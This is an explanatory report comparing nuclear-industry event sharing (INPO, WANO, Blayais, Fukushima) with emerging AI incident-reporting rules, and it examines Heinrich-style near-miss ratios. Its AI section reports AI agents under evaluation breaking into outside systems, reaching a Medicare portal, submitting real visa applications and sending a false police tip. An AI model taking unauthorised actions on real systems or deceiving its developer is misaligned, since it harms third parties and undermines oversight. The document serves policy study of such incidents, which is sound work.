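US plants produced several thousand event reports a year in the early 1980s. The NRC noted in 1982 that screening them all would be expensive for any one utility, so INPO screens them centrally. A plant must send INPO a provisional record of the most urgent events within six working days and a complete record of routine ones within 90 days. INPO's analysts then decide whether other plants need to know about each event.

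If they do, INPO issues a report at one of four levels. Level 1 and 2 reports contain recommendations that members must carry out. Level 3 reports describe important events, and Level 4 reports analyse trends, but neither contains recommendations. When INPO's teams later visit a plant, they check whether its response to the recommendations has worked. Babcock and Wilcox had no such check in 1978, when Kelly and Dunn each assumed that someone else was sending out their guidance.

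In 2016, INPO noticed a worsening trend in events involving reactor operators and responded with a Level 1 report called *Line of Sight to the Reactor Core*. The Utilities Service Alliance, a group of plant owners, organised assessments at eight of its nine plants in 2018 to find any gaps before INPO's evaluators could grade a recommendation as unsatisfactory. A plant that prepares for an inspection this way may make real improvements, or may just learn what the inspectors want to see.

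### Why utilities comply

INPO influences utilities mainly through direct access to the people who run them. After a major visit, the team gives the plant an overall score from 1 to 5 and presents the results to the company's chief executive. If the company does not fix a serious problem, INPO's chief executive can raise it with the company's chief executive and then its board. INPO can also suspend the company's membership, but it can't fine the company or close a reactor.

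A poor evaluation can also raise a utility's insurance premiums. Many utilities insure their plants through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which they own collectively, and have authorised INPO to give it their evaluation reports. A government regulator, the NRC, also backs INPO. If INPO discovers that a plant has broken federal rules, it tells the plant's managers, and if they don't report the violation to the NRC, INPO makes sure that the NRC finds out.

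The utilities accept this partly because an accident at one plant would hurt them all. INPO gives the same explanation for the industry's continuing support. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, calls the arrangement "communitarian regulation" and argues that it has been surprisingly successful. A utility could still save money by leaving safety improvements to others, but the scores, premiums and visits make that harder.

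### The World Association of Nuclear Operators

The Chernobyl accident of 1986 showed that operators also depended on the safety of plants in other countries. In 1989, operators from around the world signed the charter of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). According to WANO (2019), it began with regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo and an office in London. INPO runs the Atlanta centre, whose members include every US nuclear utility, as well as companies in countries such as Canada, Romania and South Africa.

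WANO's main tool is the *peer review*, in which a team of specialists from other organisations visits a plant and compares its work with agreed standards. The first took place at Paks in Hungary in 1992. In the Atlanta region, a team usually has 18 to 25 members. They watch maintenance and other work, and test how control-room crews handle simulated emergencies. Their report, which the industry keeps confidential, describes the plant's strengths and the areas that need improvement.

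WANO has a harder time enforcing its recommendations than INPO does in the United States because its members answer to many national regulators and don't all share an insurer or electricity market. It therefore depends more on persuasion and on its members' wish to look competent to their peers.

### The flood at Blayais

The Blayais plant has four reactors on low ground beside the Gironde estuary in south-west France. On the evening of 27 December 1999, a storm cut the auxiliary power line to all four. Two also lost their main grid connection and shut down, and diesel generators supplied them for about three hours.

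That night, tides and exceptionally strong winds combined to send high waves up the estuary. The waves washed away part of the dike and left about 30 centimetres of water in one corner of the site, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) report *Detailed Description of Relevant Operating Experience*. The water ran through underground passages and unsealed openings into the basements of Units 1 and 2.

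Both units lost all their low-pressure injection pumps, which refill the reactor after a large leak, and the pumps that spray water inside the containment building. Unit 1 also lost half of its essential cooling-water system. There was no leak, so the reactors did not need the flooded pumps, and their steam generators kept removing heat. But floods and fallen trees kept extra staff from reaching the plant in the first hours.

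According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Report on Fukushima Daiichi NPP Precursor Events* (2014), the main mistake in the plant's flood protection was that the designers had not considered that high waves might arrive when the estuary was already high. The plant also lacked good warning criteria for severe weather, and staff needed a better way to detect water in flooded rooms.

France responded by reassessing all 19 of its nuclear plants for floods and combinations of floods. Owners sealed gaps between buildings, raised embankments and installed barriers. The French regulator, ASN, inspected the plants in 2011 and was satisfied overall, but two sites could not produce the completed procedure from their most recent alert.

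Other countries had access to the lessons. A report on the flood went into the International Reporting System, a database that the Nuclear Energy Agency and the IAEA run for governments. French specialists also prepared a study of external flooding for the IAEA in 2010. The reporting system is separate from WANO's, so the case tests international sharing in general rather than WANO alone.

Sharing is especially useful for rare hazards like this one. The Nuclear Energy Agency considered the Blayais flood about as rare as the natural disaster at Fukushima, which it described as a once-in-1,000-years event. Suppose 200 sites each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of such a flood every year. The expected number is 200 × 0.001 = 0.2 a year, or one every five years. Over a working lifetime, the industry would see several, but an operator looking only at its own records would probably never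 see one.

### What did not change at Fukushima Daiichi

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off grid power to Fukushima Daiichi, on Japan's Pacific coast. The emergency diesel generators started as designed. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded the site. It was far larger than the plant was designed to withstand, and it disabled generators, many of the batteries and the pumps that supplied emergency cooling water. The operators lost instruments and cooling, and the cores of three reactors suffered severe damage.

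More than eleven years after Blayais, a single flood could still disable several safety systems in several reactors at once. Mark Hibbs and James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace thought this was avoidable. According to Breaking Energy's *Fukushima Meltdown Didn't Have to Happen* (2012), they concluded that the measures alone that other operators took after Blayais would have helped significantly.

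The Nuclear Energy Agency found that each of the main events that began the accident had already happened elsewhere. A turbine fire at India's Narora plant, for example, had left it without power for about 17 hours, and the crew had cooled the reactor with diesel-driven fire pumps. But no earlier event had combined so many failures or been so severe. Copying the French repairs might therefore not have been enough, since a door that keeps out 30 centimetres of water can fail under a tsunami. The more useful lesson was to recalculate how large a flood could be and to ask what would still work if the barriers failed.

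The agency did not investigate why the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had failed to prepare, but it compared TEPCO's handling of updated tsunami information to Davis-Besse's long failure to deal with corrosion. According to a study by the International House of Japan (2026), a criminal investigation and trials revealed how TEPCO's management had deferred protective measures. A better database would not have solved that problem. The study argues that managers should not ignore their engineers' technical judgement without a valid reason when lives are at stake.

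Cost probably matters too. The agency quotes a study by Edward Blandford and Michael May, which found that plants more often adopted lessons that also made them run more efficiently, and were slower to adopt those that required immediate spending to protect against an uncertain disaster, such as a flood.

The agency concluded that the international system produced enough lessons to prevent accidents and that the difficulty was acting on them in time. But the group that wrote the report also helps to produce those lessons, and it regards its job as finished once it has distributed them. WANO likewise said that the accident "was not a failure of WANO", though it admitted gaps in its work (World Nuclear News, *Moves to strengthen WANO*, 2011). INPO (2012) was blunter, saying that both TEPCO and the broader industry had been unprepared. It seems too generous to judge a system meant to prevent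 accidents from recurring only by whether its reports arrived.

The Blayais report and the memos written before Three Mile Island stand out in hindsight. The agency warned that there are very many significant lessons and that each plant has to decide which to act on first.

### WANO's reforms

In October 2011, WANO's members voted unanimously to strengthen the organisation. WANO had focused on preventing accidents, and it now added emergency preparedness and severe accident management. According to WANO's *Peer Review*, it also moved towards reviewing each plant every four years, with a follow-up after two. Review teams also began to visit company headquarters, which is relevant to Fukushima because TEPCO's management made the decision to delay protection. *WANO expands scope of activities*, an article reposted by Kearney (2011), says members would also face sanctions for non-compliance.

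WANO still does not evaluate plant designs or recommend changes to them, according to the Nuclear Plant Journal (2018). Its reviewers can check whether managers take proper care of the features the plant relies on for safety. But if a plant's emergency generators are in a basement that could flood, WANO's role does not include recommending that they be moved. The utility and its national regulator have to deal with that kind of weakness.

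Reviews can also catch problems that new safety measures create. At the Ohi plant in Japan, managers spent so much effort on meeting the rules introduced after Fukushima that staff performance and safety during shutdowns got worse. WANO says that a peer review found these weaknesses in 2015 and that the plant then made improvements. The example plausibly shows the value of an outside view, but WANO chose it to promote its own reviews.

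### Has sharing made plants safer?

INPO reports that US plants are performing at record levels. The typical plant is available to produce more than 93% of its maximum output, and unplanned shutdowns have become much less frequent over the decades. These figures are encouraging, but they mostly measure reliability, and a plant can run for years without interruption while a dangerous defect develops, as Davis-Besse did before 2002. In 2003, INPO began visiting plants to look for similar leaks and corrosion.

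It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement is due to INPO. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from NEI, the industry's trade association, credits the utilities, the NRC and INPO, as well as rules that concentrate on the largest risks. Operators have also had decades to correct early faults in their designs, although ageing equipment brings new ones. In competitive electricity markets, owners lose money whenever a reactor stops. If they close their least reliable plants, the fleet's average reliability rises. Every US operator has belonged to INPO continuously, so researchers have no comparable non-members to study.

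INPO says that its Level 1 reports have reversed several bad trends. This is weak evidence, because INPO tends to issue these reports when the figures are unusually bad. If US reactors averaged 50 emergency shutdowns a year, chance alone would typically move the count up or down by about seven (the square root of 50). After a year with 64, the next year's count would probably be lower even if INPO did nothing. A fairer test would be to introduce the recommendations at some plants before others and compare the two groups.

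The improvement has not been steady. In a review of 2010, the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry's safety record, found that problems that plants had recognised but misdiagnosed or left unresolved often caused significant events or made them worse. According to the Utilities Service Alliance, INPO issued a report called SOER 10-2 because significant events had become more frequent.

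Emergency shutdowns increased in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows. INPO traced the equipment failures to four plant systems, including feedwater and main transformers. In its chapter of the NRC report, dated January 2025, INPO says that the industry wants to halve consequential events from their 2021 level by 2030, and that this is "proving to be challenging." It also says that increasingly complex US export controls have limited what it can share with WANO. WANO's chief executive, Naoki Chigusa, said at its 2026 general meeting that the industry would need to "learn faster" as nuclear power expands (World Nuclear News, *WANO stresses importance of collaboration for nuclear growth*, 2026).

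### The case for and against confidentiality

INPO and its members do not publish evaluations of individual plants, and members avoid using INPO's documents in lawsuits. INPO argues that employees speak frankly to its teams because they trust that the information will stay private and serve only to improve the plant. If outsiders used the reports against a company, INPO would find it harder to get information. This argument is plausible, since engineers have good reason to withhold remarks they expect to appear in a newspaper or a courtroom.

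But secrecy prevents the public from finding out which plants INPO considers weakest, or whether they improved, and it forces outsiders to rely largely on INPO's account of its own success. The NRC is a partial check, because it gets some of INPO's data and can observe some evaluations if the plants involved agree. Employees continue to talk to INPO's teams even though the results can raise their company's insurance premiums, which suggests that candour doesn't require complete secrecy.

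INPO could allow a better check, without publishing what anyone said, by giving independent researchers its old scores under a confidentiality agreement. The researchers could compare the scores with the NRC's public list of precursors. If plants with poor scores later had more precursors than plants with good scores, that would be evidence that the evaluations detect real danger. The researchers would have to allow for the extra help that INPO gives weak plants, since successful help would make the original scores look less accurate.

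## How AI incidents are reported and shared

Several governments now expect AI developers to report incidents, but AI has no equivalent of INPO to spread the lessons and check that companies apply them. The rules are new, and most cover only harm that has already occurred. They were first seriously tested in 2026, when developers disclosed that AI agents had entered external computer systems during training and testing.

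### Who must report, and how fast

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most advanced AI models, often called frontier models. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert law enforcement within 24 hours if the threat is imminent. The law's definition of an incident mostly requires actual harm, such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. But one clause covers a kind of near miss, in which a model deceives its developer to get around safeguards in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

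New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It follows California's law closely but shortens the deadline to 72 hours.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the EU's AI Office. The code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A model can therefore misbehave without causing an incident that the law requires developers to report. In *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, the consultant Hennis (2026) argues that companies should cover such cases with their own reporting rules.

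In October 2026, a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies that they must disclose incidents and repair the damage ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). The task force called this a national security obligation but named no penalty or means of enforcement in its statement, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*.

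A week later, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued voluntary guidance that explicitly covers near misses. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a *control incident* as an event in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight. A *control near-miss* stops short of this but creates a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of it. The agencies ask companies to share information about both once they have met their legal duties, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains.

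| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline after discovery | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if the danger is imminent | Mostly excluded |
| New York, RAISE Act | State government | 72 hours | Mostly excluded |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Excluded |
| White House task force | Federal government | "Immediately" | Unclear |
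| Federal agencies' key practices | NIST and NSA | None (voluntary) | Included |

On 25 September, after a summit between the two presidents, the United States also announced a channel with China for AI incidents, Axios reported. It is unclear whether the channel will cover near misses. Each government can share only what it knows, so the channel depends on each country's own reporting rules.

The federal definition of a control incident leaves out some serious events. If a hacker hides instructions in a web page and an agent obeys them, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed, so they don't class the event as mainly a control incident. This makes the records more useful for studying how agents go wrong by themselves, although the harm to the damaged system's owner may be the same in either case.

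Other developers may learn little from the mandatory reports. *SB 53* exempts these reports from public-records requests. State legislators and the governor can see them, but companies may first remove what they consider trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025). The Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, starting on 1 January 2027 (State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). This report might reveal a trend, but it could arrive many months after other companies needed the warning.

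### How long the 2026 incidents went unnoticed

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents took more than 17,000 actions before Hugging Face contained the intrusion, according to *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), an Oman Observer opinion article by a former head of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

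On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, and two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own. METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although the agents were supposed to be working in isolation. These investigations were voluntary. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, says they produced concrete lessons but left important questions open because their scope was limited. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons among developers.

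In June, OpenAI's agents had also gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it on 10 September, which was 84 days after the breach according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. OpenAI therefore took at least six weeks to notice the access and another 10 to 40 days to report it.

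In a third case, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during testing on 18 July. Anthropic detected this 72 days later, in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. The police criticised the delay, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found out | When the affected party heard from the developer |
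|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face had already found the attack |
| Medicare portal | June | August | 10 September |
| False police tip | 18 July | Late September | Early October |

Legal deadlines usually run from the day a developer discovers an incident, so they would have made only a limited difference here. The Philadelphia police would have received notice days earlier under a 24-hour rule, and could have received it ten weeks earlier with better monitoring. For the Medicare portal, a deadline of one to three days would have shortened the delay by at least a week and perhaps more than a month, but most of the delay probably came before OpenAI knew about the incident.

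### Could one warning have prevented the next incident?

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. The models had been told they were in an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the internet. Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May. Between July and October, four developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised actions by AI agents, about half of which reached an outside party. These figures come from a TechRadar article by an executive of the security company Mitiga, whose own tally is over 80. The gap between the two counts is a good reason for a common definition and a public register.

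It is unclear whether Anthropic, Google and Meta used the same evaluator. If they did, that evaluator may have been the only organisation able to notice the same mistake at several companies. But it would have had good reason to stay quiet, since it depended on the developers for work. SB 53 does not protect evaluation providers from retaliation for reporting, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out.

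If Anthropic had noticed the first breach in April and warned other developers within 15 days, the warning would have arrived by mid-May, about a month before the Medicare access and two months before the attack on Hugging Face. Developers could have checked that their test machines were actually offline. That might have stopped another breach with the same cause, but it would have done less to stop agents that found their own way past a barrier.

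Nobody could have sent that warning, because nobody had noticed the breach. The most effective warning was the public attack on Hugging Face, which the company investigated. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that the attack prompted developers to look, and that they quickly found similar incidents that had gone undiscovered or undisclosed.

Even a public warning did not prevent every repetition. An Anthropic model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US visa application. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead. It did this once in May and 19 times in August. The department processed none of the applications and learned about them from Anthropic on 8 October.

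If Anthropic had caught the first application, it could have prevented the other 19. By August it also knew about the attack on Hugging Face and its own three breaches, all of which showed that agents in tests could reach real systems, but some tests apparently still lacked effective controls. A test may need some internet access, in which case someone has to decide which actions to block. Better sharing between companies would not have solved this problem, because Anthropic already had the information.

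### What should count as an incident

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes making near misses reportable without asking staff to guess how much harm might have followed. Before releasing a frontier model, the developer would write a "national security case", a safety case limited to extreme threats. Any event that weakened a claim in that case would count as an incident. The developer would have 24 hours to notify a government agency, which could investigate the cause and require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

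For example, a developer might claim that its model cannot help someone without cyber expertise carry out a certain kind of attack on critical infrastructure. If the developer then finds the model coaching a user through such an attack on an electrical substation, it must report this, whether or not the attack succeeds. Ortega contrasts this requirement with the OECD's definition of a serious AI hazard, an event that "could plausibly lead to" serious harm. An employee without expertise in water systems may not be able to judge whether an attack on a treatment plant could plausibly lead to such harm. The new federal definition of a near miss has the same weakness, because staff have to decide which risks were "reasonably foreseeable".

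A developer could avoid reporting under Ortega's scheme by claiming very little. Ortega suggests the agency could review each case beforehand and insist on general claims, such as "the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk". But the more general the claim, the harder it is to tell whether an event weakens it, so some of the guesswork would return. The proposal also covers only models the public can use. OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents happened during training and testing, so the scheme would have missed them unless lawmakers had extended it to internal use, which Ortega says they could do in principle.

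Nuclear plants follow an easier rule. The NRC requires them to report any event that activates one of a list of safety systems, such as emergency core cooling, and some failures of equipment that was not needed at the time. In 2024 a Connecticut utility reported that a plant's secondary containment had been out of action for eight hours, although nothing suggested that a meltdown was near. AI developers have no common design from which to draw such a list, but they could agree on a few observable triggers. They might report every case in which a test agent contacts a real outside system without permission or interferes with its own monitoring. The visa applications and the break-in at Hugging Face would both have qualified, and developers would not have needed to estimate what else might have happened.

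GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of the most serious events, rules on what data AI developers must keep, and more reliable ways to identify which agent took which action. Better identification would have helped in the Hugging Face attack, which the victim found before OpenAI knew that its agents were behind it.

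### Why a company might not report

A full incident report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that these details would also be valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor. The federal practices are voluntary, but they increase the company's legal risk because, according to National Law Review, courts may come to treat them as the standard for reasonable conduct.

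GovAI proposes trying "safe harbour" arrangements, which protect companies that report early and candidly. In November the White House task force urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software vendor's website. Stopping regulators from using the report itself as evidence should encourage candour, but also excusing the conduct it describes would let a company neglect its safeguards and then escape the consequences by admitting it.

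Developers can also warn each other about problems privately. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. But outsiders can't easily tell how much the members share, and the agreement did not prevent the repeated problems of 2026.

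### An INPO for AI

Two articles in 2026 proposed a body for AI modelled on INPO. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power*, by a member of INPO's advisory board, argues that regulation has two jobs, learning about new risks and punishing companies that break rules, and that INPO succeeded by concentrating on the first. It proposes that experts from AI companies inspect one another's work. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* argues that such a body is in the companies' own interest because a disaster at one could discredit them all, as Three Mile Island discredited the nuclear industry.

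Competition is a bigger obstacle for AI than it was for nuclear power. Most American utilities in 1979 had local monopolies, so an engineer who visited another company's plant was unlikely to help anyone take its customers. An AI engineer who inspects a rival's training methods could learn how to build a better product. The Los Angeles Times article concedes that companies will not want to lend key employees or expose their intellectual property, but argues that a review body could hire enough other capable engineers who care about safety if it paid them well. This seems possible, though these engineers would need to stay current with methods that companies try to keep secret.

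Antitrust law is a bigger concern for some kinds of cooperation between AI companies than for others. Sharing a warning that test machines may be connected to the internet has little effect on competition. If companies agree to delay their next models, however, a court could see this as rivals restricting supply, even if safety is the real reason. A review body could reduce this legal risk by sharing descriptions of faults and leaving release decisions to each company or to the government.

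It helps that a warning has to reach only a handful of leading developers. But because there are so few, every reviewer from the industry works for a direct competitor. And a fault in one company's test environment may not exist at another, or may take a different form.

INPO also has the NRC's backing, whereas the lack of a credible government threat may be AI's biggest problem, according to the Los Angeles Times article. Newcomers may also choose not to join. INPO membership is voluntary, and Futurism's *There's a Glaring Safety Problem With Nuclear Energy Startups* cites E&E News reporting that only one of nine nuclear start-ups had signed up.

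An industry body would also miss incidents involving people who download a model and run it themselves, because the model's original developer may never learn of them. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Matias and Zhang cite this as a reason for independent incident reporting that goes beyond frontier developers.

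### Who checks that the lesson was applied

Under the federal practices, a company should verify before restarting its agents that the strengthened controls would have caught the original incident, for example by replaying it. GovAI would go further and require developers to plan their repairs, with someone checking that they carry them out. INPO's evaluators make such checks at nuclear plants, but no inspector yet does so across the AI industry.

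On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "embedded evaluators", outside experts who work inside AI companies and examine their risks. He committed Anthropic to the idea, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Evaluators who are present every day could notice problems the company has missed and check whether engineers have fixed earlier ones. Their effectiveness will depend on who pays them, what they can see, and whether they can warn people outside the company without its permission.

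Six companies have made similar promises under a voluntary White House accord signed on 29 September. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

The US government is still building its own incident-reporting system. The White House task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. One of its leaders, the defence official Emil Michael, is to build the channel for incident reports, but the first meeting discussed no new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). NIST plans a separate group in which companies and researchers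 can exchange lessons (MeriTalk, *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*). On 18 November, California recommended further legislation, including continuing oversight of developers, to fill what it considers a federal gap (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

The former head of CISA proposed a council of government officials and AI developers that would meet weekly to review incidents, near misses and new capabilities. The council would send its assessment to one senior White House official, who would be responsible for deciding what to do next. Nobody at Babcock and Wilcox had that responsibility in 1978. A council could also share lessons from each company's incidents with its competitors' auditors. An auditor who works at only one company can check whether it has fixed its own mistakes, but without those lessons may not know which of its rivals'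 mistakes to look for.

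## Near-miss pyramids and process-safety indicators

Companies that collect incident reports usually count them, and many take a falling count as a sign that a serious accident has become less likely. The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance engineer who estimated in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that out of 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a major injury. In 1969 Frank Bird, who worked for another insurer, reported that for each serious injury there were 10 minor injuries, 30 accidents that damaged only property and 600 incidents that did no visible harm. Safety trainers usually draw these figures as a pyramid, with the serious injury at the top.

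### Where the ratios came from

Nobody can check Heinrich's figures, because his files are missing. In *Reviewing Heinrich*, Manuele (2011) recounts asking Dan Petersen, who co-wrote a later edition of Heinrich's book, whether he had found them. Petersen had to rely on the earlier editions. The first three editions don't give the size of the study behind the ratio. The fourth, published 28 years after the first, lists over 5,000 cases. At Heinrich's ratio, more than 4,500 of those would have been accidents without injury, and companies rarely kept files on these. Manuele, a safety consultant, doubts that the database ever existed.

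Heinrich also changed his account of what the 330 accidents had in common. He wrote in the first edition that they all had the same cause, in the second that they were similar, and in the third that they were of the same kind and involved the same person. He never explained the changes. Manuele tests the last version on a builder who steps backwards through an unguarded opening on the tenth floor and who, by Heinrich's ratio, would have a ten-in-eleven chance of escaping unhurt.

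People have also misunderstood the word "major". Heinrich applied it to any injury reported to an insurer or a state compensation official, and he used "minor" for a scratch or bruise that needed only first aid. Manuele heard one speaker describe the 29 minor injuries as serious and the one major injury as a death.

Bird's study is better documented. He derived the ratio between serious injuries, minor injuries and property damage by analysing about 1.75 million accident reports from 297 companies. His figure of 600 incidents that could have caused harm came instead from some 4,000 hours of interviews with workers, so it depends on what they remembered and were willing to mention. The companies belonged to 21 industries, and the combined ratio may not fit any one of them.

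### Paper cuts and explosions

People use the pyramid to claim both that the ratio between small and large accidents is stable and that a company can reduce large accidents by reducing small ones. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because a ratio that has been stable for years can change as soon as someone acts on it.

Suppose a chemical site has 200 paper cuts and 20 small gas leaks a year, and each leak has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an explosion. The site can expect an explosion about once every 50 years. The table compares two safety campaigns.

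| | Before | Paper cuts halved | Leaks halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper cuts per year | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Gas leaks per year | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| All minor events per year | 220 | 120 | 210 |
| Average years between explosions | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The campaign against paper cuts reduces minor events by 45% but doesn't make explosions less likely. A manager who trusted the old ratio of minor events to explosions would now expect an explosion every 92 years. The campaign against leaks barely changes the total number of minor events but halves the risk of an explosion.

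So cutting the base of the pyramid cuts the top only if the events removed share a cause with the serious accident. The chance that one leads to the other must also stay the same. If the site stops only the leaks in the open air, where gas disperses harmlessly, it could halve the number of leaks and still have almost as many explosions. (Anyone who estimates rare AI failures from common ones needs the same two conditions.)

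American insurance data suggest that the ratio of minor to serious injuries changes as workplaces improve. Claims for work injuries became less frequent between 1999 and 2003, and small claims fell fastest. Manuele reports that, after adjustment for inflation, claims under $2,000 fell about three times as much as claims of $10,000 to $50,000, and about five times as much as claims above $50,000. Part of this gap may arise because cost is an imperfect measure of severity, since rising medical prices can push the same injury into a higher band.

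### Do small accidents predict deaths?

American mines must report injuries to the federal government, along with certain dangerous events that hurt nobody, such as roof falls and fires. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, used these reports to follow 27,446 mines from 2000 to 2012. They tested whether a mine with more incidents in one year was more likely to have a death the next. There were 668 mine-years with at least one death, roughly one in every 300 active mine-years.

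The table shows how much the odds of a death rose with each extra incident in the previous year. An odds ratio of 1.10 means the odds were 10% higher. The last column adjusts for the hours worked at the mine and the other three kinds of incident.

| One more of these in the previous year | Odds ratio, by itself | Odds ratio, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted workdays | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
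| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Event without injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

The unadjusted figures support a link at every level, but large mines have more incidents of every kind, including deaths. After the adjustment, the two categories that contain most of the injuries no longer predict deaths. Yorio and Moore warn that the adjustment may also hide some real effects, since hours worked and injuries rise together. The true effects are probably between the unadjusted and adjusted figures.

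The link for events without injury may have another explanation. Nearly three-quarters of these events were roof falls, a hazard of underground mining. The adjusted model does not separate underground mines from surface ones, and almost half the mines in the sample produced sand and gravel. A high count could therefore partly reflect that a mine is underground, where work is more dangerous anyway.

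Yorio and Moore found no fixed ratio. They say it would take about 83 events without injury to raise the risk of a death as much as one permanently disabling injury does. But odds ratios multiply, so their unadjusted results imply about 25 such events (1.08 to the 25th power is about 6.8) and their adjusted results about 16.

They found a clearer pyramid when they grouped mines by the total number of workdays lost. Mines that lost more than 100 days in a year had 17 times the odds of a death the next year, compared with mines that lost none, or 2.7 times after adjusting for hours worked. Mines that lost 1 to 16 days had no higher adjusted odds than mines that lost none. However, the researchers chose this grouping after trying several, which makes a neat pattern easier to find, so someone would need to test the same grouping on new data.

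Even if minor injuries strongly predicted deaths, that would not show that preventing minor injuries prevents deaths. A badly run mine may have more of both, so an inspector could reasonably use injury counts to decide which mines to visit first. But giving workers better gloves would reduce the injury count without improving how the mine is run. Yorio and Moore conclude that companies that reduce minor accidents should expect serious ones to decline too, by an unknown amount. Their study did not test this, because it compared injury counts without looking at what the mines had done to change them.

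### Ratios that depend on the hazard

*Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020) presented the same mining data to people in the industry and listed the leading causes at each level of severity. The table shows some of these causes.

| Cause | Share of deaths | Share of injuries with lost or restricted days | Share of events without injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered haulage, such as trucks | 28.9% | 10.0% | 0.4% |
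| Machinery | 18.8% | 11.3% | not in top ten |
| Slip or fall | 9.8% | 24.7% | not in top ten |
| Roof fall | 8.8% | 3.4% | 73.2% |
| Handling material | not in top ten | 33.7% | not in top ten |

Handling material caused a third of lost-day injuries but at most about 1.3% of deaths, since it was not among the ten leading causes of death. If the mines had halved these injuries, total lost-day injuries would have fallen by about 17% and deaths by less than 1%. This is similar to the invented site with its paper cuts. Roof falls are different because they usually hurt nobody but can kill.

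In the Netherlands, the ratio of deaths to total victims for all hazards combined looked stable while the underlying hazards changed. Dutch inspectors investigate accidents at work that cause death, permanent injury or admission to hospital. Bellamy, Manuel and Oh (2014), in *Investigated Serious Occupational Accidents in The Netherlands, 1998–2009*, sorted about 23,000 of these into 36 types of hazard. Deaths and total victims both declined over the period, but the share of victims who died stayed between 3.3% and 4.4% every year, about as steady as one could expect with an average of 76 deaths a year.

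But nine of the 36 hazards accounted for 47 of the average yearly drop of 49 victims. These included moving machine parts, falls from roofs and scaffolds, and explosions. Ladders, falling objects and moving vehicles together caused over a fifth of the serious accidents, and those accidents did not decline. The number of people trapped between objects rose. A safety manager who watched only the total would not have known which protections were working.

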